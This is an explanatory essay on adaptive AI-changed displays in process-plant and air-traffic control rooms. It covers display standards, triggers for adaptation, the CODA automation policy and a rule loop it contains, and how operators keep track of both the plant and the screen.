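# Keeping operators in command of the process and the interface when AI adapts the display

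## Control rooms, displays and what it means for a display to adapt

An adaptive display is one that a computer system changes automatically to suit what is happening or who is watching. In refineries, chemical works, paper mills and power stations, the displays are the control room's screens, alarms and on-screen controls. Operators use them to monitor and control the plant from a desk. The process, meaning the physical activity they control, happens inside pipes and vessels that they cannot see from there.

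Engineers have mostly built these screens to stay fixed, with each reading in the same place every day. AI makes it practical to change the display, for example by enlarging a reading that is starting to drift or hiding steady ones. Operators then have to keep track of both the plant and the screen.

### The control room and its screens

A distributed control system (DCS), such as ABB's 800xA or Honeywell's Experion PKS, handles most of the minute-by-minute control of a modern plant. Sensors send it temperatures, pressures, flows and levels. Its controllers compare each reading with a target, called the setpoint, and adjust valves and pumps to reduce the difference. Operators choose setpoints, watch the results and take over by hand when the automation performs poorly. The industry calls everything people use to monitor and operate the control system the human-machine interface (HMI), or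 more plainly, the display.

A separator from the oil and gas industry serves as an example. Wells deliver a mixture of oil, gas and water. The mixture flows into the separator, a large closed vessel, and slows down, so gas collects at the top and water settles beneath the oil. A real separator has many instruments, but this example needs only three items: the liquid level, the pressure of the gas above it, and the outlet valve through which liquid leaves. In this example, the level is normally 50 per cent of the vessel's height. An alarm sounds at 70 per cent, and at 85 per cent the safety system shuts the unit down, which operators call a trip. The pressure is normally 10 bar. A controller holds the level steady by opening the valve when the liquid rises and closing it when the liquid falls.

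The operator's screen shows the separator as a process graphic, a schematic drawing of the vessel and its pipes with live values beside them. Clicking the valve opens its faceplate, a small window for controlling that device, where the operator can switch the valve from automatic to manual and set its opening. A trend plots a reading over time, so the operator can tell a level that has stayed at 60 per cent all night from one that has risen from 50 to 60 per cent in the last quarter of an hour. The alarm list shows alarms from the whole plant.

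Many of these graphics are poor because of how they were first made. In *How to Maximize Operator Effectiveness with a High-Performance HMI*, Bill Hollifield recalls that control engineers of his generation received systems with blank screens and no guidance on how to fill them, so they copied the plant's piping and instrumentation drawings and covered them with live numbers. He says most operators now have well over a thousand numbers and status indications, spread over dozens of graphics, and must compare each with a normal value they have memorised. His remedy is to draw the normal range, alarm limit and trip limit next to the reading, so that operators can glance along a row of bars for two seconds and see which values are off and by how much. Backgrounds stay grey, and only abnormal conditions appear in bright colour.

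ISA-101, a 2015 standard from the International Society of Automation, arranges displays in four levels. The International Electrotechnical Commission derived its own standard from it, IEC's *Human machine interfaces for process automation systems* (2024), and kept the levels:

- Level 1 shows the operator's whole area of responsibility at a glance, often on a wall screen. Operators do not control anything from it. The separator might appear there as one small trend among many.
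- Level 2 covers one unit, such as the separator, with the readings and controls for most routine work. Hollifield puts the typical number at about a dozen per operator.
- Level 3 gives the detail of a single piece of equipment or control scheme, for diagnosing a fault.
- Level 4 goes down to subsystems and individual sensors.

The same quantity can take a different form at each level. David Lee, who chairs ISA's standards board, gives the example of a flow that appears as a number at Level 3, a bar at Level 2 and a trend at Level 1. His article in Processing Magazine, *Bridging the gap between automation and operator awareness in the process industries*, also passes on the rule of thumb that any Level 2 display should be one click away and anything below it at most two. Lee writes that most companies still run mainly Level 3 and Level 4 graphics. Their operators cannot fit everything they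 need on their screens, so they wait for alarms to point out trouble. In Control Global's *Advice on implementing ANSI/ISA standards for operator interfaces*, Bonnie Ramey, a control engineer at DuPont, explains that ISA-101 does not specify colours or shapes, so two plants can both follow it and have displays that look quite different.

Hollifield describes a 2009 test in which the Electric Power Research Institute compared old and new graphics on the training simulator of a coal-fired power station. One task was a runback, an immediate cut to half output that can drop the plant to zero if the operator gets it wrong. Operators had trained for a decade to do it with a dozen different screens, some of which they opened to adjust a single item. For the test, the designers put all the controls and trends for a runback on two screens, which operators rated far superior. Hollifield is a consultant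 who works on such redesigns, and "several operators" is a small sample. Still, the result is easy to believe, and it shows that fitting a display to the situation can help operators. Doing so doesn't require AI, since the runback screens were fixed and operators opened them when they wanted them.

### Why operators depend on the screen

Lee notes that operators used to work close to their equipment and could see, hear or even smell a change. Remote control rooms took that away. Automation has also removed the feel for a plant that operators gained from steering it by hand all day, because they now mostly watch the automation run it.

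Slow processes make the watching harder. Öberg (2026), in *When Interfaces Adapt*, a master's thesis prepared with ABB, interviewed a performance manager in oil and gas who described irregular surges of liquid arriving from the wells. Badly tuned controllers sometimes amplify these surges and pass them downstream, so operators take manual control. They may then wait hours, or until a later shift, to see what a changed setpoint has done. Someone in that position cannot quickly test a belief about the plant by trying something. The screen, with its trends, is most of the evidence there is. (Öberg's interviews need some care. The abstract speaks of eight operators, but only two of the eight participants were an operator or a leader of operators, both in pulp and paper. The others were mainly designers and managers.)

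*Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Shahab, Destro and Braatz, 2025) points out that operators in a highly automated plant may step in only after the control system has reached its limits, which is a bad time to start working out what is happening. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the reasons for keeping people in the control room. Some tasks have consequences serious enough to call for human judgement, and some are too hard or too costly to automate. People also handle events that designers did not foresee, and they are the last line of defence when automation fails. This is a problem for adaptive displays, because a plant most needs its operators during events that nobody anticipated, including the display's designers.

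Operators need the screen to support their situation awareness and their mental model, two terms from psychology. Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1995 as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator watching the separator sees the level at 62 per cent, realises that more liquid is coming in than going out, and expects the alarm in about ten minutes. A mental model is the operator's working knowledge of how a system behaves, which makes it possible to understand the situation and anticipate what comes next. Hollifield's operators use a mental model when they compare a thousand numbers with the normal values they remember.

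People form mental models of displays as well as of plants. For this reason, *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) makes consistency a basic rule, and users should never have to wonder whether a label or colour means something else on the next page. The guide is for the particle accelerators at Fermilab rather than for a process plant, but operators there also know their machine mainly through screens.

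### Adaptive, adaptable, and what can change

Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk, in *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*, draw the basic distinction. A system is adaptable if the user can change it, and adaptive if it changes itself on the strength of its own assumptions about what the user needs. They were writing about teaching software and office programs, and the distinction carries over to control rooms without trouble. Between the two ends they place intermediate steps, five in all. Applied to the separator they run as follows:

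1. The AI hides the pressure reading, and the operator has no say.
2. The AI announces that it is about to hide the pressure reading, then does so.
3. The AI offers several arrangements, and the operator picks one.
4. The operator asks for a start-up view of the separator, and the system builds it.
5. The operator rearranges the readings by hand, with no prompting.

Writers on the subject do not always keep to this usage. Öberg, for example, defines adaptive interfaces as "adaptable interfaces" that change with the context. Adaptive displays are also confused with adaptive automation, which O'Hara and Higgins define as a real-time change in how much of the work the automation does, triggered by conditions such as high workload or poor performance. Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the operator and the automation, whereas an adaptive display changes what is on the screen.

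Changes to the display and changes to who does the work often happen together. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, sort adaptations into four kinds by what changes: who does a task, when it happens, how person and machine exchange information, and what information the machine presents. One example is the Communications Scheduler, a military system. When it detects that a soldier is overloaded, it takes over sorting incoming messages, reorders them, and stops sending them automatically, so the soldier has to fetch them. A single change in workload thus triggers three of the four kinds of adaptation. A soldier who notices only that the messages have stopped may not realise that a machine is now deciding which of them are urgent.

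On a control-room display, six things can change.

| What changes | Example on the separator display |
|---|---|
| Emphasis | The level reading grows larger and brighter as it climbs towards 70 per cent. |
| Content | The pressure reading disappears while the pressure is steady. |
| Layout | The level trend moves from a corner to the centre of the screen. |
| Navigation | The separator's Level 2 display opens by itself when the level alarm sounds. |
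| Alarms | The low-flow alarm stays silent during a planned shutdown. |
| Guidance | A panel lists the steps that ended the last high-level alarm. |

Some of the six adaptations are not new. O'Hara and Higgins mention automatic display retrieval (the navigation row) among the uses of automation in nuclear plants. Lee describes alarms that depend on plant conditions as an established technique against alarm floods, which are bursts of more than ten alarms in ten minutes that can overwhelm an operator. The adaptations are also not equally welcome. The two paper-mill workers in Öberg's study liked the idea of guidance during a disturbance but were wary of a display that rearranges itself.

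### Two models to keep correct

Suppose a fault on the gas side lets the separator's pressure fall from 10 bar to 6, while the pressure in the pipe beyond the outlet valve stays at 2 bar. The pressure difference across the valve halves, from 8 bar to 4. Because the flow of liquid through a valve varies roughly with the square root of that difference, about 30 per cent less liquid leaves at the same opening. The level begins to rise, and the controller opens the valve wider until the level returns to 50 per cent. The controller has worked as intended, but it has also hidden the fault. The only visible sign is that the valve is further open than usual, which leaves it less room to open if the pressure keeps falling.

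With a fixed display, an operator who wonders about the valve can find out by looking at the pressure. Suppose instead that an AI hid the pressure reading an hour ago because it was steady, and will show it again only when the pressure reaches its alarm limit of 5 bar. The operator knows that the AI hides steady readings, so he or she takes the blank space to mean that the pressure is still steady, when it means only that the pressure has not yet reached 5 bar. This operator may understand separators perfectly well and still misread the display.

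An adaptive display therefore requires the operator to have two correct mental models, one of the process and one of the display, and an error in the second can cause an error in the first. A configuration is what the system shows, hides, emphasises or automates at a given moment. Configuration awareness is the operator's knowledge of which configuration is active and what it implies for the current task. The number of configurations can grow quickly. If the AI can show or hide each of three readings independently, there are eight possible displays of the separator; with ten readings there are 1,024. Operators of fixed displays also spend effort finding and opening screens, but the information each screen includes does not depend on what an algorithm did earlier.

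An AI specialist whom Öberg interviewed accepted that adaptation adds a layer for operators to track, but thought this worthwhile if the AI removes other work that they like even less. Much of the argument over adaptive displays is about this trade-off. Evidence is needed on how much searching and sorting the AI saves, how much checking of the AI it adds, and whether the balance still holds in an emergency.

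### Where industry stands in late 2026

Öberg describes operators who still rely on static screens. Where plants use adaptive or AI tools, these tend to be added alongside the control system rather than built into it. The paper-mill operator in the study uses an AI monitoring system that is mostly reliable but can freeze when values diverge widely, and then a person has to step in to keep the process running.

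New products follow the same pattern. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a company release from September 2026, announces AI agents that supplement existing alarm limits by learning how thousands of plant readings normally move together and flagging departures before conventional alarms sound. Some software that changes what operators see or hear is already in service. Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%* (2026) describes an alarm-management product at the Rompetrol refinery. A reduction that large greatly changes an operator's day, but the report does not present the product as AI.

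Suppliers are now promising more. In November 2026 Vimal Kapur, the chief executive of Honeywell Technologies, argued that automation in refineries and elsewhere has outgrown the people who run it and that AI, which his company sells, is the solution, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*. Mark Robens of Siemens Energy, whose views appear in Larson (2026), *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation*, instead stresses that AI in power plants depends first on control systems that people can trust.

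The most ambitious project so far is at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, where the petrochemical company Borouge makes plastics. Borouge and Honeywell began a proof of concept there in 2025 and said they aimed to create the industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation, as Indian Chemical News' *Borouge, Honeywell collaborate for AI-powered autonomous operations* (2025) reported that June. Borouge declared the proof of concept complete in January 2026. Its statement, which Automation.com carried as *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), confirms that the work took place in a live production environment. Borouge has not reported measured gains there, only a forecast that the results "indicate the potential" for up to 20 per cent more efficiency, 20 per cent less downtime and up to 15 per cent lower operating costs.

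On 9 June 2026 Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, which makes recommendations and takes some decisions automatically. Honeywell says the product brings autonomous control rooms "into production", but in the same statement it calls the Ruwais work a "live proof-of-concept" and says Borouge is still assessing whether to extend it to its other facilities. Commercial release is planned for the third quarter of 2026. The firmest figure in the statement comes from several pilots, in which the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. Honeywell does not report how often those predictions were right or how many incidents the platform did not predict.

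So far there has been a trial in a working plant and a number of pilots, but an autonomous control room in routine service has only been announced. Honeywell expects the product to widen each operator's area of responsibility and to let less experienced people run plants with a veteran's knowledge. Neither company describes what the operators at Ruwais see on their screens when an agent acts on their behalf.

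## How the system decides when and what to change on the display

Like the separator's level controller, an adaptive display runs in a loop. It senses, infers and then changes what it shows. Its task is harder than the controller's because it must estimate what a person needs to see.

On a morning when the separator's level is rising, the loop might run like this:

1. Sensing: the system reads the level, the pressure, the valve opening and the alarm list. It may also log which screens the operator opens and how quickly he or she answers alarms. Some experimental systems add sensors worn on the body.
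2. Inference: from the last quarter of an hour of readings, the system calculates that the level will reach the 70 per cent alarm in about ten minutes. From the alarms and clicks, it estimates that the operator is busy with another unit.
3. Change: these estimates satisfy the trigger, which is the condition that designers chose for changing the display. The system moves the level trend to the centre of the screen, then starts again with fresh readings.

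Each step can go wrong. A level sensor can stick, rapid clicking can come from a careful operator as easily as from an overloaded one, and the enlarged trend can cover something the operator was reading.

The loop can also reinforce itself because operators, unlike the liquid in a level control loop, search for information the system hides. Suppose the system treats frequent clicking as a sign of high workload and responds by hiding steady readings. An operator looking for a hidden reading clicks more, so the workload estimate rises and the system hides more readings.

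### What can set off a change

In their review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins sort the triggers for adaptive automation by what the system monitors. Five kinds of trigger matter most for displays.

| Trigger | Example on the separator display |
|---|---|
| Operator command | The operator presses a button, and the start-up view opens. |
| Plant event | The separator trips, and a shutdown view replaces the normal one. |
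| Task load | Ten alarms arrive within ten minutes, and the system hides steady readings. |
| Operator performance | A high-level alarm goes unanswered for two minutes, and the level trend moves to the centre. |
| Physiological state | Signals from a headset suggest overload, and the system cuts the screen down to essentials. |

Most of the experiments in the review changed how much work the automation did, not what was on the screen, and many of the participants were students supervising simulated drones. So the results apply to plant displays only by analogy, but they do show how each kind of trigger tends to succeed or fail.

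People generally like to make the change themselves. O'Hara and Higgins report an experiment by Kidwell and colleagues (2012) in which participants supervised several autonomous vehicles. Participants performed better and felt more confident when they requested changes in automation than when the system made changes in response to their scores, but their workload was also higher. Asking for help takes effort when an operator has the least to spare, and in earlier research operators sometimes decided not to ask.

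Using plant events to trigger display changes spares the operator that effort, and a computer can detect a trip far more easily than an operator's state of mind. In 2016 the reviewers visited NuScale, a designer of small nuclear reactors, whose planned control room had a large overview display that would rearrange itself after a disturbance, depending on the cause. Operators would no longer have to find the right display and would be less likely to open the wrong one. The chapter that describes this display nevertheless ends by calling the industry's adaptive systems "all operator commanded". The review reports no experimental test of the NuScale display. Event triggers also rely on the assumption that the same event creates the same needs, whether the crew is fresh or tired and whether one unit or three are in trouble.

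Task load is a count of the work waiting, such as the number of targets on a map or alarms on a list. Experiments that used task load to trigger changes gave mixed results. Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) found that when the number of targets rose, adaptive help preserved threat detection better than constant help did, but no better than no help. In a follow-up by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011), switching between levels of automation harmed performance when load was high, perhaps because it distracted people who were already busy. This is a serious objection to using task load as a trigger, because it makes the system switch when load is high.

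Triggers based on performance did better. Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) asked university students to notice changes on a map while supervising air and ground vehicles. The students noticed the most changes, and reported the lowest workload, when automated help switched on only after their detection had fallen below a set score. Help that was always on came second. It is difficult to find something to score in a control room, because a plant operator may wait until a later shift to see what one new setpoint has done, whereas a drone supervisor may classify dozens of images in an hour. Performance triggers also act late, because an operator has to miss things before help arrives.

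Physiological triggers are meant to act before anyone makes a mistake. The best-designed test in the review is by Sebok and colleagues (2003), who used electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Participants had to keep a moving marker on target. One group received help when their EEG suggested a rising workload, a second received it on the same schedule as the first regardless of their own workload, and a third received it at random. The EEG group tracked best and reported the lowest workload, so the timing of the help mattered as well as the amount. Wilson and Russell (2007) reported a 50 per cent improvement from help triggered by brain, heart and eye signals, but they compared it only with no help, so the gain may have come from the help itself rather than its timing. These signals also change quickly, vary from person to person and respond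 to emotion and even to speaking, which makes them awkward to use in a room where people talk all day.

Designers can combine triggers so that one makes up for another's weaknesses. In a study by Li and colleagues (2013), participants steering a simulated robot arm could request a change or leave it to a performance trigger, and they could override the automatic changes. The combination generally gave the best performance and the lowest workload. Of the two triggers used alone, participants preferred making the request themselves, partly because the automatic changes sometimes came unexpectedly and confused them.

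### Why a display flickers

Designers must choose the value at which each trigger takes effect. O'Hara and Higgins warn that if a measurement crosses that value every few seconds, the configuration will change just as often.

Suppose the separator display enlarges the level trend when the level reaches 60 per cent and shrinks it again when the level falls below 60. The table uses invented readings to compare this rule with one that enlarges the trend at 60 per cent but shrinks it only at 56.

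| Minute | Level (%) | One threshold: 60 | Two thresholds: 60 up, 56 down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | Small | Small |
| 2 | 61 | Large | Large |
| 3 | 59 | Small | Large |
| 4 | 62 | Large | Large |
| 5 | 59 | Small | Large |
| 6 | 61 | Large | Large |
| 7 | 57 | Small | Large |
| 8 | 55 | Small | Small |

With two thresholds, the trend graph changes size twice in eight minutes, compared with six times with one. Engineers call the two-threshold arrangement hysteresis, meaning that the response depends on the measurement's earlier values as well as its current one. At 59 per cent, for example, the graph may be large or small, depending on which threshold the level crossed last. The operator sees fewer changes but has to remember which threshold that was.

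Hysteresis does not help if the swings are wider than the gap between the thresholds. Surges from the wells might drive the level from 55 to 62 per cent and back every few minutes, crossing both thresholds each time. Designers can then add a dwell time, which is how long a condition must last before the display responds. Taylor and colleagues (2013), whose work O'Hara and Higgins cite, recommend a slight delay so that the display does not change for a passing peak, since each change briefly lowers the operator's performance.

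Waiting also shortens the operator's warning. If the level climbs by one percentage point a minute, it takes ten minutes to go from 60 per cent to the alarm at 70. A dwell time of five minutes would use up half the warning time that the larger trend was supposed to give.

### A published policy: CODA

The Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA), a European research project for air traffic controllers who guide aircraft between airports, provides an unusually complete example of such rules. Marsman, Lingam and colleagues describe its early strategies, which they drew from research literature and interviews with operational experts, in *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) present the detailed policy in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*.

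CODA moves routine tasks between the controller and a digital assistant, and the display shows who has each one. The assistant may, for example, handle a change to the code that identifies an aircraft on radar, but it may not handle tasks that keep aircraft apart. A speed change can therefore go to the assistant if it smooths the traffic flow, but it stays with the controller if it prevents a conflict.

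The system has three modes. In Manual, the assistant only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it starts the takeover, notifies the controller and gives them a short time to veto it. Veyrié and colleagues chose three because more modes would be harder to keep track of, while two would leave no middle step between doing everything by hand and letting the assistant act first.

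Three indices determine the mode. They measure traffic, task load and the controller's mental state, which the system estimates from physiological and behavioural signals. Each index is low, medium or high, counted as 1, 2 or 3, and the system produces one value for the present and another for the near future. A high mental-state index means that the controller has little capacity to spare. The score for each index is

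S = wc·Xc + wp·Xp

where Xc is the current value, Xp is the predicted value, and the weights wc and wp add up to 1. A larger wp makes the system act earlier but rely more on its forecasts. The overall score is the highest of the three, not their average.

Veyrié and colleagues publish the following rules but no numbers for the thresholds or times. The numbers in the last column are invented for a worked example.

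| Change of mode | Published condition | Invented values |
|---|---|---|
| Manual to Proactive-Light | The score stays at or above a threshold for a minimum time. | 2.0 for 1 minute |
| Proactive-Light to Proactive-Strong | The score stays at or above a higher threshold for a minimum time, and the mental-state estimate is reliable. | 2.6 for 1 minute; confidence of at least 0.7 |
| Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light | The score stays at or below a threshold for a minimum time, or the mental-state estimate becomes unavailable or unreliable. | 2.0 for 3 minutes; confidence below 0.7 |
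| Proactive-Light to Manual | The score stays at or below a lower threshold for a minimum time, or the mental-state estimate becomes unavailable or unreliable. | 1.4 for 3 minutes; confidence below 0.7 |

Suppose the weights are 0.4 for the present and 0.6 for the forecast, and several aircraft are about to enter the controller's airspace.

- Traffic is medium now and high in the forecast: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6.
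- Task load is low now and medium in the forecast: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6.
- Mental state is medium in both, with a confidence of 0.8: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.0.

The overall score is 2.6. After one minute, CODA moves from Manual to Proactive-Light and offers to take some routine tasks. If nothing changes for another minute, it moves to Proactive-Strong and begins taking them. If the headset then slips and the confidence drops to 0.5, CODA returns to Proactive-Light because it no longer has a reliable estimate of how the controller is coping.

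With these numbers, the hysteresis also has a weakness, because each index moves in whole steps and makes the score jump. Suppose current traffic stays medium, the other two indices are low, and the traffic forecast alternates between low and medium. The score then alternates between 1.4 and 2.0, and every jump reaches a threshold for changing mode. The two thresholds don't prevent repeated mode changes here, so only the minimum times keep the mode steady. A designer would have to set the thresholds further apart or smooth the forecast.

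Because the overall score is the highest of the individual scores, a high and reliable mental-state index sets it to 3 even in an almost empty sky. The formula alone would then move the system to Proactive-Strong. Elsewhere in the paper, Veyrié and colleagues say mental state supports this step when traffic or task load also shows demand, but the printed formula omits this condition.

### A loop in the printed rules

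The rules have a more awkward problem when demand is high and the mental-state estimate is missing. Suppose the system is in Manual, current and forecast traffic are both high, and the controller isn't wearing the headset. The overall score is 3, so after one minute the system moves to Proactive-Light, which it may do without a mental-state estimate. But the last rule returns it to Manual if the estimate "becomes unavailable/low-confidence". If that phrase covers an estimate that is already missing, the system drops straight back to Manual. The score is still 3, so a minute later it moves up again. The controller would see offers of help appear and vanish about once a minute while traffic is high.

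If the word "becomes" refers only to the moment when the estimate is lost, a system that started without an estimate stays in Proactive-Light without cycling. Veyrié and colleagues probably intended something like this, since they also write that without a reliable estimate CODA can "at most recommend support". They allow a stricter setting that keeps the system in Manual. Either policy is stable if the programmer applies it consistently, by removing the missing-estimate condition from the last rule or by requiring a reliable estimate to leave Manual.

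Hysteresis cannot stop this cycle, because the missing estimate bypasses the thresholds. A longer minimum time in each mode would only slow it down. The fault is easy to overlook because each rule is sensible on its own, and someone would notice it only by tracing the rules in sequence with one input missing.

### From 729 combinations to a short list of questions

Each of the three indices has a present and a predicted value, which gives six inputs. Each input has three possible levels, so there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, far too many for a controller to learn or a safety analyst to review one by one.

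Veyrié and colleagues therefore train a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, such as whether the traffic forecast is high. Each answer determines the next question, and each path ends with an instruction to increase automation, decrease it or leave it unchanged. The paper's example allows at most four questions in a row, so with yes-or-no questions the tree has at most 16 end points. With 16, each would cover about 46 of the 729 combinations on average. Each path can use at most four of the six inputs, which makes the rules easier to remember but means the tree must ignore some differences between situations.

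In CODA, the threshold rules run the system, and the tree mainly lets engineers inspect the policy before anyone uses it. Veyrié and colleagues also want to use the tree to produce the reasons shown to controllers. That would be safe only if the tree and the thresholds agree. Otherwise a controller could receive a clear explanation of a rule that did not cause the change. As a further check on the policy, the team collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about which action suited which situation.

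### What controllers said, and what happened in the simulator

The team held three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. The participants included eight instructors with more than 15 years' experience each, three student controllers, and two engineering students.

The controllers were willing to hand over routine tasks, but when they reviewed the final prototype they complained that "you cannot see what CODA is doing". The prototype gave them five seconds to veto a takeover, which they called much too short. They asked for ten seconds, or preferably fifteen. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any time before the assistant had started it. They wanted mode changes to appear on the timeline five or six minutes ahead, because a change affects plans they are already making, and they found three minutes' notice uncomfortable. They wanted only a simple warning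 about their own fatigue, with details available on request.

These comments are specific enough to design from, but the figures for the veto and the preview came from the last workshop, which only two controllers attended, so the team rightly treats them as requirements to test. Timing also depends closely on the job. A separator operator whose process changes over hours might want a much longer preview than a controller whose aircraft will leave the area in minutes.

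A separate trial tested a version of CODA in a realistic simulator in Madrid in March 2025. Four air traffic controllers worked through scenarios in which traffic built up gradually, eased off or arrived in two sudden peaks (Bonelli, 2025, *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*). The equipment listed in CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) includes an EEG headset and a sensor for skin conductance, which sweating changes.

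The trial did not test the policy described above. For technical reasons the prototype assigned whole flights rather than individual tasks, and it had two levels of autonomy instead of three modes. At the low level the controller approved each proposal. At the high level the system assigned flights automatically and the controller could take them back.

Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic, but no significant change in mental workload. The project team attributes the lack of change to the effort of learning the system and the need to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. The result is disappointing for a system meant to anticipate and relieve peaks in workload, and it supports the worry that an adaptive system can replace one kind of work with another. Forecasts of workload and fatigue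 matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and barely changed.

A notice from CODA (2025) summarising the project's validation gives a more favourable account and lists workload among the improvements. It covers a workshop and a smaller simulation as well as the Madrid trial, which may explain the difference. The trial had four participants, too few to settle whether workload improved. The trial also provides no evidence about the published thresholds, dwell times or three-mode logic, which still need to be tested separately.

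### Rules, learned models and generated displays

CODA's threshold policy is a set of fixed rules. A designer could instead train a model to choose the configuration, or let a language model build the display. One useful way to compare these three approaches is by whether an operator who knows the state of the plant could predict what the screen will look like five minutes from now.

| Method | What it can do | What the operator can predict |
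|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Make changes that designers planned for known situations | When the display will change and how, if the operator can see the inputs |
| Learned model | Weigh many signals at once and use patterns that nobody wrote down | The possible layouts, if designers fixed them, but often not the moment of change |
| Generated display | Build a view that no designer prepared | Little about the layout or contents, unless designers restrict the parts |

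An operator can predict exactly what a fixed rule will do, but only if its inputs are visible. Someone who knows that the level trend enlarges when the level reaches 60 per cent, and sees the level at 58 and rising, knows the display is about to change. CODA's formula fits on one line, but controllers cannot feel their own mental-state index move from medium to high. The formula would be much easier to follow if it used only traffic and task load. Fixed rules also become more numerous, and sensible rules can combine badly, as the missing-estimate cycle shows.

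A learned model derives its rules from past data. For example, it might learn that experienced operators open the separator's pressure trend whenever the outlet valve has been unusually far open for some time, and then start opening the trend for everyone. This could reveal the hidden pressure fault described earlier, even if no designer had thought of it. In an experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe, Lackey and colleagues (2015) showed that a statistical model could use brain, heart and eye measurements, along with people's own workload ratings, to predict how well they supervised a simulated drone. They did not use the predictions to change anything, so the study shows only that such a trigger is feasible.

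Operators of a learned system have to work out from experience how it behaves. They may do so quite well in ordinary conditions, where they see many examples, but badly in rare ones. Retraining can then change that behavior without any visible sign. A shallow decision tree like CODA's is a reasonable compromise, since the computer learns the rules but people can read them and remove any they consider unsafe.

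In a generative interface, a language model writes the content of the screen, or even the code that draws it, in response to a request or a situation, rather than selecting a prepared layout. Google released a public version of this in November 2025, when its Gemini app began building small interactive pages to answer questions. If a plant operator asked why the separator's outlet valve was so far open, the model could assemble a view of the valve, the vessel pressure and the downstream pressure, even if nobody had designed a screen with that combination.

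That ability is most attractive in the unforeseen events for which plants keep operators in the control room, but a mistake would also be hardest to notice then. If the model left out the vessel pressure, the display could look just as clean and complete as a correct one. Two similar requests might produce different arrangements, so an operator would not know what should appear in a given part of the screen. Testers could not check every configuration in advance, because there would be no list of them.

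Research on aircraft cockpits suggests a more restrained use. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to guide pilots through preflight tasks in virtual reality. It changes the content of the guidance, and whether pilots receive it as images, sound or text, according to their estimated cognitive state. These changes follow rules drawn from existing theories. The researchers tested the system with pilots against a baseline and a version that adapted at random. Like the random and matched schedules in the EEG experiment, the random version can separate the benefit of well-timed changes from the effect of change in general. Preflight work is a safer place to start than flight because the aircraft is still on the ground.

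A plant could restrict the model in a similar way. Designers might keep the separator's level, pressure and alarms in fixed positions and give the model one panel, which it would have to fill using only approved trends and readings. A fixed rule could determine when the panel opens. Operators still couldn't predict the panel's exact contents, but they would know where to look for it and which parts of the screen the model could never change.

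## How operators learn a display and what a changed layout costs them

Operators who use the same display every day learn where the separator's pressure reading is and look straight at it. If an adaptive display moves or hides that reading, they have to search for it, often after looking in the old place first. Adaptation can still save time overall, because operators also do plenty of searching on fixed screens. Whether it does depends on how often the system shows the right information and how long operators take to recover when it doesn't.

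### From searching to remembering

A new operator facing a screen of 40 readings might check four a second and, on average, find the right one about halfway through, after five seconds. A few weeks later, the same operator remembers where it is and finds it in one glance. Adding readings lengthens the search for a new operator but makes little difference to one who remembers the position.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, present a model that predicts how long people take to act on a nuclear control-room display. In the experiment, students and experienced operators followed written procedures and checked values on a simulated display. The model estimates how hard an item is to find from the number of other items on the screen and how many have similar names, with separate settings for students and operators. Its predictions were off by about 3.2 seconds on average, so it is too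 imprecise to judge small changes in layout. The experiment did not test what happens when items move.

The paper-mill operator in Öberg's study described the result of this learning as a "trained overview" and expected that changing it would add work and slow the search for faults. A leader of operators at a paper mill compared a display that changes with context to a computer desktop on which someone has moved the folders. These are plausible expectations from two people, not measurements.

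Fixed positions also let operators read several values as one pattern. When gas-side pressure falls in the separator, the pressure bar is low, the valve bar is high and the level bar is normal. If the three bars are always side by side, an experienced operator can recognise that combination without reading a number. If the pressure bar moves elsewhere, all three values are still available, but the operator has to put the pattern together from memory. It would be worse if a temperature bar replaced the pressure bar, because an operator glancing at that spot out of habit could mistake the temperature for the pressure.

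### A large plant behind a few screens

Older control rooms had a separate place on the wall for nearly every instrument and switch, and operators walked along the panels to check them. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, contrast these rooms with computer-based ones, which may have hundreds or thousands of displays but show only a few at a time. Researchers call this narrow view the keyhole effect. A large shared overview screen partly compensates for it.

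The keyhole creates extra work. O'Hara and colleagues define interface management tasks as actions that operators perform on the interface rather than on the plant, such as finding a display, arranging windows or setting up a workstation. For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they reviewed published research, interviewed experts from several industries, walked through scenarios at seven process-control facilities and ran two simulator studies. They found evidence of two harmful effects:

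- Operators pay attention to the interface and do worse at monitoring and controlling the plant.
- When workload is high, operators cut back on interface work and so fail to retrieve information they may need.

The second effect is the best argument for adaptive displays. An operator dealing with alarms from two units may never open the separator's pressure trend, even though it would explain why the outlet valve is open so far. With a fixed display, the operator has to think of the trend, find it and open it at the busiest moment. An adaptive display could show it automatically.

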